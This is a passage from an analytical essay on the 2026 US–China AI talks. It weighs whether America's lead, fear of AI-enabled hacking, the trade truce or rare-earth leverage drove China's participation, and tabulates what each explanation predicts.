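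It is not clear whether the dialogue has met under its new name. EconoTimes still listed the next session for November 17. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the November date to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, so the leaders' conversation there may have been the promised exchange. Bessent did not mention a separate session when he described the results of the trip. The clearest example of officials from both sides discussing AI in person is still the New York meeting in September, which took place before the dialogue formally existed.

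### What Washington did not offer

None of these results limits capability, and Trump did not seek such a limit. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

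The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before that meeting, so the United States was still building its lead while it negotiated. Unlike NATO in 1979, the United States did not tell China under what conditions it would stop.

Nobody asked China to give up the race in 2026, let alone offered it good terms, so the talks are not evidence that it would refuse. They do raise a doubt about the United States, because a government that is ahead and dislikes regulation may not want the restraint that the lead is meant to secure.

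Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new controls. China could have restricted rare earths again, as it had a year earlier, which weakens any claim by supporters of the strategy that it had no better option. Perhaps China preferred to protect the trade truce, or thought the new rule would do little harm.

### How Beijing describes the talks

Chinese officials present the two countries as equals. In May, when Bessent was crediting the American lead, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve AI governance together. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account, Xi proposed in September that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

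China has long objected to any other description. In March 2021, at a meeting in Alaska, Yang Jiechi, then the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, told the Americans that they were not qualified to speak to China from a position of strength. He said that speaking to China this way would not have been acceptable even 20 or 30 years earlier, when China was much weaker. His audience included Jake Sullivan, who 18 months later announced the goal of the largest possible technological lead.

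Yang objected to the phrase but stayed for the rest of the two-day meeting, and Bessent's remarks in May and June did not stop the 2026 talks. So China's leaders will negotiate, at least about a hotline, with people who boast about being ahead. They would find it much harder to present an agreement to give up superintelligence at home as a bargain between equals, particularly if an American official had said on television that China was signing because it had lost.

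The difference in presentation was clear at Bessent's November speech. He told an audience that included the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) included his remarks about guarding against shared risks but omitted the "no illusions" remark. Xie said that both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026).

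Beijing's position on chips has barely changed since 2022, when the foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Xinhua described the November 2026 rule as "typical economic coercion". Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Yet Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were already allowed to buy. This may be because Beijing wants chip-making machines and memory, which would help it build its own industry, more than finished American chips.

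China has its own plans for governing AI. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which every country would have an equal right to develop AI whatever its political system. It opposes forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back and using technological monopolies to cut off supplies. The initiative predates Amodei's entente strategy by a year, but it rejects most of what he proposed.

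In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It is recruiting developing countries by promising to share AI, the same incentive Amodei's plan offers, but it does not ask them to support the spread of democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". To these governments, an American plan that combines safety rules with chip controls looks like a way to keep them dependent. The more of them join China's organization, the less isolated China will be when the democracies make their offer.

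Chinese experts have been fairly positive about the talks. Fudan University (2026) found that the May summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the September agreements on working-level contacts and crisis management were an attempt to make stability last. These public comments are weak evidence about the government's motives, however, because nobody in Beijing could comfortably say that China was negotiating from weakness.

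### Was the American lead the reason?

Bessent was in the room, so his explanation deserves some weight. But he also used it to argue that the United States must stay ahead, and he emphasized different things to different audiences. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November, with the ambassador listening, he described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. Ten days later he said the agreement on humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". If that is right, the American lead did not produce that agreement, which was the most demanding commitment of the year.

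The timing also fits Bessent's explanation poorly. The United States was ahead in 2023, 2024 and 2025 as well, yet after officials met in Geneva in 2024, the formal talks largely lapsed until 2026. China then agreed to more in September than it had in May, even though Kimi K3's success in July had made the gap seem smaller. This is only a small piece of evidence against his explanation, because the true gap may not have changed much.

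His claim that there would be no talks if China were leading is also ambiguous. He may have meant that a leading China would refuse to talk, but a United States in second place could easily be the one asking for guardrails. In the same May interview he called the Chinese "substantially behind us" but said they had a very advanced AI industry, according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). Washington wanted to talk to China because China was close enough to be dangerous, as Stafford and Trager's model would suggest.

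Fear of misuse explains the subject of the talks better than the lead does. Both countries have banks, power grids and hospitals that criminals could attack with a powerful model, and would have this problem even if neither led in AI. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the plan to keep such models from non-state actors followed in May. Mythos may have put AI on the agenda, but the summit was mainly about trade and would presumably have taken place without the model.

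Alarm about hacking is also hard to separate from alarm about the American lead, because Mythos was an example of both. A Chinese official who read about it would have learned that AI could find thousands of software flaws and that an American company had this ability first. Semafor mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to the model. China may have wanted to talk about the risk that criminals would use such a model, or that the US government would use it against China. Fear of criminals could lead to real cooperation, but fear of the US government would give Beijing a reason to find out what the Americans have and build the same thing.

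The trade truce best explains when and how the talks happened. Bessent and He Lifeng, the two governments' trade negotiators, discussed AI during trade talks. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interprets Xi's approach in May as an attempt to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls while China dealt with economic problems at home. An AI dialogue would suit that purpose well because it requires China to give up almost nothing, pleases a president who likes summits, and gives American officials a reason not to upset the relationship. If this was the aim, it was only partly achieved, since the truce survived but Washington still tightened the chip controls.

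China also had leverage, mainly over rare earths. In September the two sides extended the truce by only two months, and American officials complained that deliveries of the metals were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Reuters reported during the May summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Bessent's account leaves out China's leverage. That leverage helps explain why the United States entered the talks and kept returning, but it explains less about why China wanted to discuss AI there.

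These explanations can all be partly true. The truce probably brought the leaders together, and new hacking abilities probably gave them something urgent to discuss. The American lead may have made China more interested, since a country that is behind has more to learn from exchanging test methods. But the lead isn't needed to explain any of the year's results, since two evenly matched countries would also have had reason to agree to all of them.

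### What could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation leads to a different expectation about what China will do next.

| If the main reason is | China or the United States should |
|---|---|
| The American lead | China offers more as the gap widens and loses interest if its models draw level |
| Fear of criminals and terrorists | China restricts its own most dangerous open-weight models, however far behind it is |
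| Fear of American hacking | China asks for limits on what governments do with AI, and for access to the strongest models |
| The trade truce | China lets the AI dialogue lapse if the truce collapses |
| China's leverage | The United States eases tariffs or chip controls when rare earth deliveries slow |

The earliest test may come in January 2027, when the truce expires unless the two governments extend it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce failed and the incident channel still went into operation, trade would look much less important as a motive for the talks. If China moved the AI talks from trade negotiators to security officials and engineers, that would also suggest a motive beyond trade, since people who want only to protect a truce have little need for experts on testing models.

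Moonshot says it limited the hacking ability of its October model, which is already a little evidence on open-weight models. If Beijing required this of every Chinese lab, it would be giving up something useful to reduce a shared danger. That would be hard to explain as a gesture to keep trade talks going, though Beijing might also do it to protect its own networks, without mentioning the United States.

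Bessent's explanation is hard to test because the American lead in AI rarely changes on its own. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the lead grows, but so does fear of what such models can do. A better test would be a period in which Chinese models caught up while the danger stayed about the same. If China then left the talks, Bessent would have a good case. If it stayed and proposed tighter rules, the lead was probably never the main reason for the talks.

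Records of what China asked for in private would be better evidence than any of this. Historians learned a good deal about Stalin's aims in 1946 from his cables to Molotov, but they had to wait decades to read them.
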